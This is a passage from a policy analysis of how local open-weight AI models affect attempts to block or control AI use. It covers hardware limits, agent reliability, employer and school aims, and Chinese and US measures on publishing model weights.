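Setting up a local model also takes some skill. The user has to choose a version that fits the machine, and with a bad choice the model may run very slowly or fail to load. Even with enough memory, a model can perform poorly because the software that runs it can be a severe bottleneck, as Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* points out. These difficulties are similar to the friction that Roberts describes in China, and many people who could run a local model probably won't bother.

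Weaker models are at the greatest disadvantage on long agent tasks, because one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 61% chance of finishing a 50-step task without an error. At 97%, the chance is 22%.

Artificial Analysis's test of agents shows how large the difference can be. It uses Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. Kimi K2.6 was rated 1190 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1494, so on the usual Elo scale Kimi K2.6 would produce the better work only about 15% of the time. The same two models were less than 7 points apart on Epoch's general index. Kimi K3 then reached 1668 on the agent test, ahead of GPT-5.5, but it would produce better work than Fable 5, rated 1760, only about 37% of the time.

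The largest open models have therefore closed much of this gap, but they don't fit on a home computer. Agents also write far more text than a person reads, so speed matters more. Writing 100,000 tokens would take at least 27 minutes on the RTX 3090 with a 15 GB model, and 76 minutes on the office laptop with a 4 GB one.

A local model's knowledge also ends when its training does. To answer a question about this week's news, it has to search the web, and those searches cross the network. They look like ordinary browsing, so a network operator is unlikely to connect them with AI. But the operator can still block the websites the model uses, and in a country with a strict allowlist, the model could reach only the sites the government has approved.

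### Which aims still hold?

Local models defeat some purposes of network control and leave others almost untouched.

| Aim | What local models change |
|---|---|
| Keep the strongest hosted models from a user | Little, because a local model is a weaker substitute |
| Stop all use of AI | The control fails for anyone with a suitable computer |
| Keep confidential documents inside an organisation | Local use can help |
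| Find out who uses AI at work | Network logs miss it, so the employer needs software on the laptop |
| Keep a dangerous capability from the public | The control works only until an open model has the same capability |

Local models do little to undermine Anthropic's attempt to keep Claude from Chinese laboratories, for example, because a laboratory that wants Claude's answers can't get them from a different model. They are a much bigger problem for a school that wants pupils to write without any AI, because a pupil with a gaming computer at home can run a capable model that no filter can block.

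Downloadable weights are also a problem for a government that objects to what foreign chatbots say. Chinese models often refuse to discuss subjects censored in China, but people who have the weights can retrain a model to answer and share the new version.

The limit on controlling dangerous capabilities is already visible in cybersecurity. When a software company publishes a security fix before users receive it, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An AI company's refusal to serve an attacker would not have prevented this, because the attacker could have used the open model. It would still have withheld the stronger hosted models, which are six to seven months ahead by Epoch's measure. That lead gives defenders some time to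 fix flaws before open models can find them.

An employer that blocks chatbots mainly to keep its data in-house may be able to solve that problem with a local model. It can run an open model on its own server and let staff reach it over the office network. No outside company receives the prompts, and the employer can keep a record of use without decrypting other traffic. One graphics card is enough to run a model like Qwen3.8-27B for a small team, but a large company would need many more to serve everyone at once.

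An agent running on a local model can still send a document to a website if the employee gives it internet access. And if the company's model is noticeably worse than a hosted one, some staff will use the hosted one on their phones, as they already do when an approved assistant disappoints them.

### Will developers keep publishing weights?

Most of the strongest open models come from China, so the future supply of such models depends heavily on the Chinese government. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Later that month, President Xi Jinping called for open source to be encouraged. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the same speech also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and argues that Beijing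 had not yet decided how to balance the two goals.

China's government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls exclude technology that is already public, and foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. The consultation closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out.

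China's draft revision of its technology export rules is fairly generous to open models. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a state news agency report, says that developers who want to publish restricted technology as open source will get an automatic licence almost as soon as they apply. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would count as an export, but putting a light version on a user's device would not.

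China would ban the export of some technology outright, including AI that generates and alters malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data. Few developers would publish such a model anyway. But general models are getting better at cyberattacks, so officials may have to decide whether the ban covers an ordinary programming model.

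The first companies to go through the new process had no trouble. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and then gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. The news came from an account linked to the state broadcaster, which also said that AI companies could carry on business as usual (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The government has an interest in reassuring foreign customers, and two approvals in the first week don't show how it would treat a much stronger model. Even if licences are automatic, officials learn what a company is about to publish, which would make it easier for them to refuse later.

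The United States is also putting pressure on the supply of models. It accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of American models and threatened investigations and sanctions. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Sanctions could discourage Western companies from hosting Moonshot's models, but they would have little effect on someone who already has the model file.

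Developers may also close their models for commercial reasons. In Epoch's data, Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as hosted services, though it gives smaller models away. If Chinese companies stopped publishing models altogether, people could still use open models from Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores about 141 on Epoch's index, 11 points below Kimi K2.6.

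People would keep every model they had already downloaded, but hosted models would continue to improve. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI gained about one point a month on Epoch's index. At that rate, a year without better open models would widen an 8-point gap to about 20 points, roughly the distance between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5. Someone who uses a local model to reword emails might hardly notice, but a programmer would have a much stronger reason to look for a way to reach hosted models.
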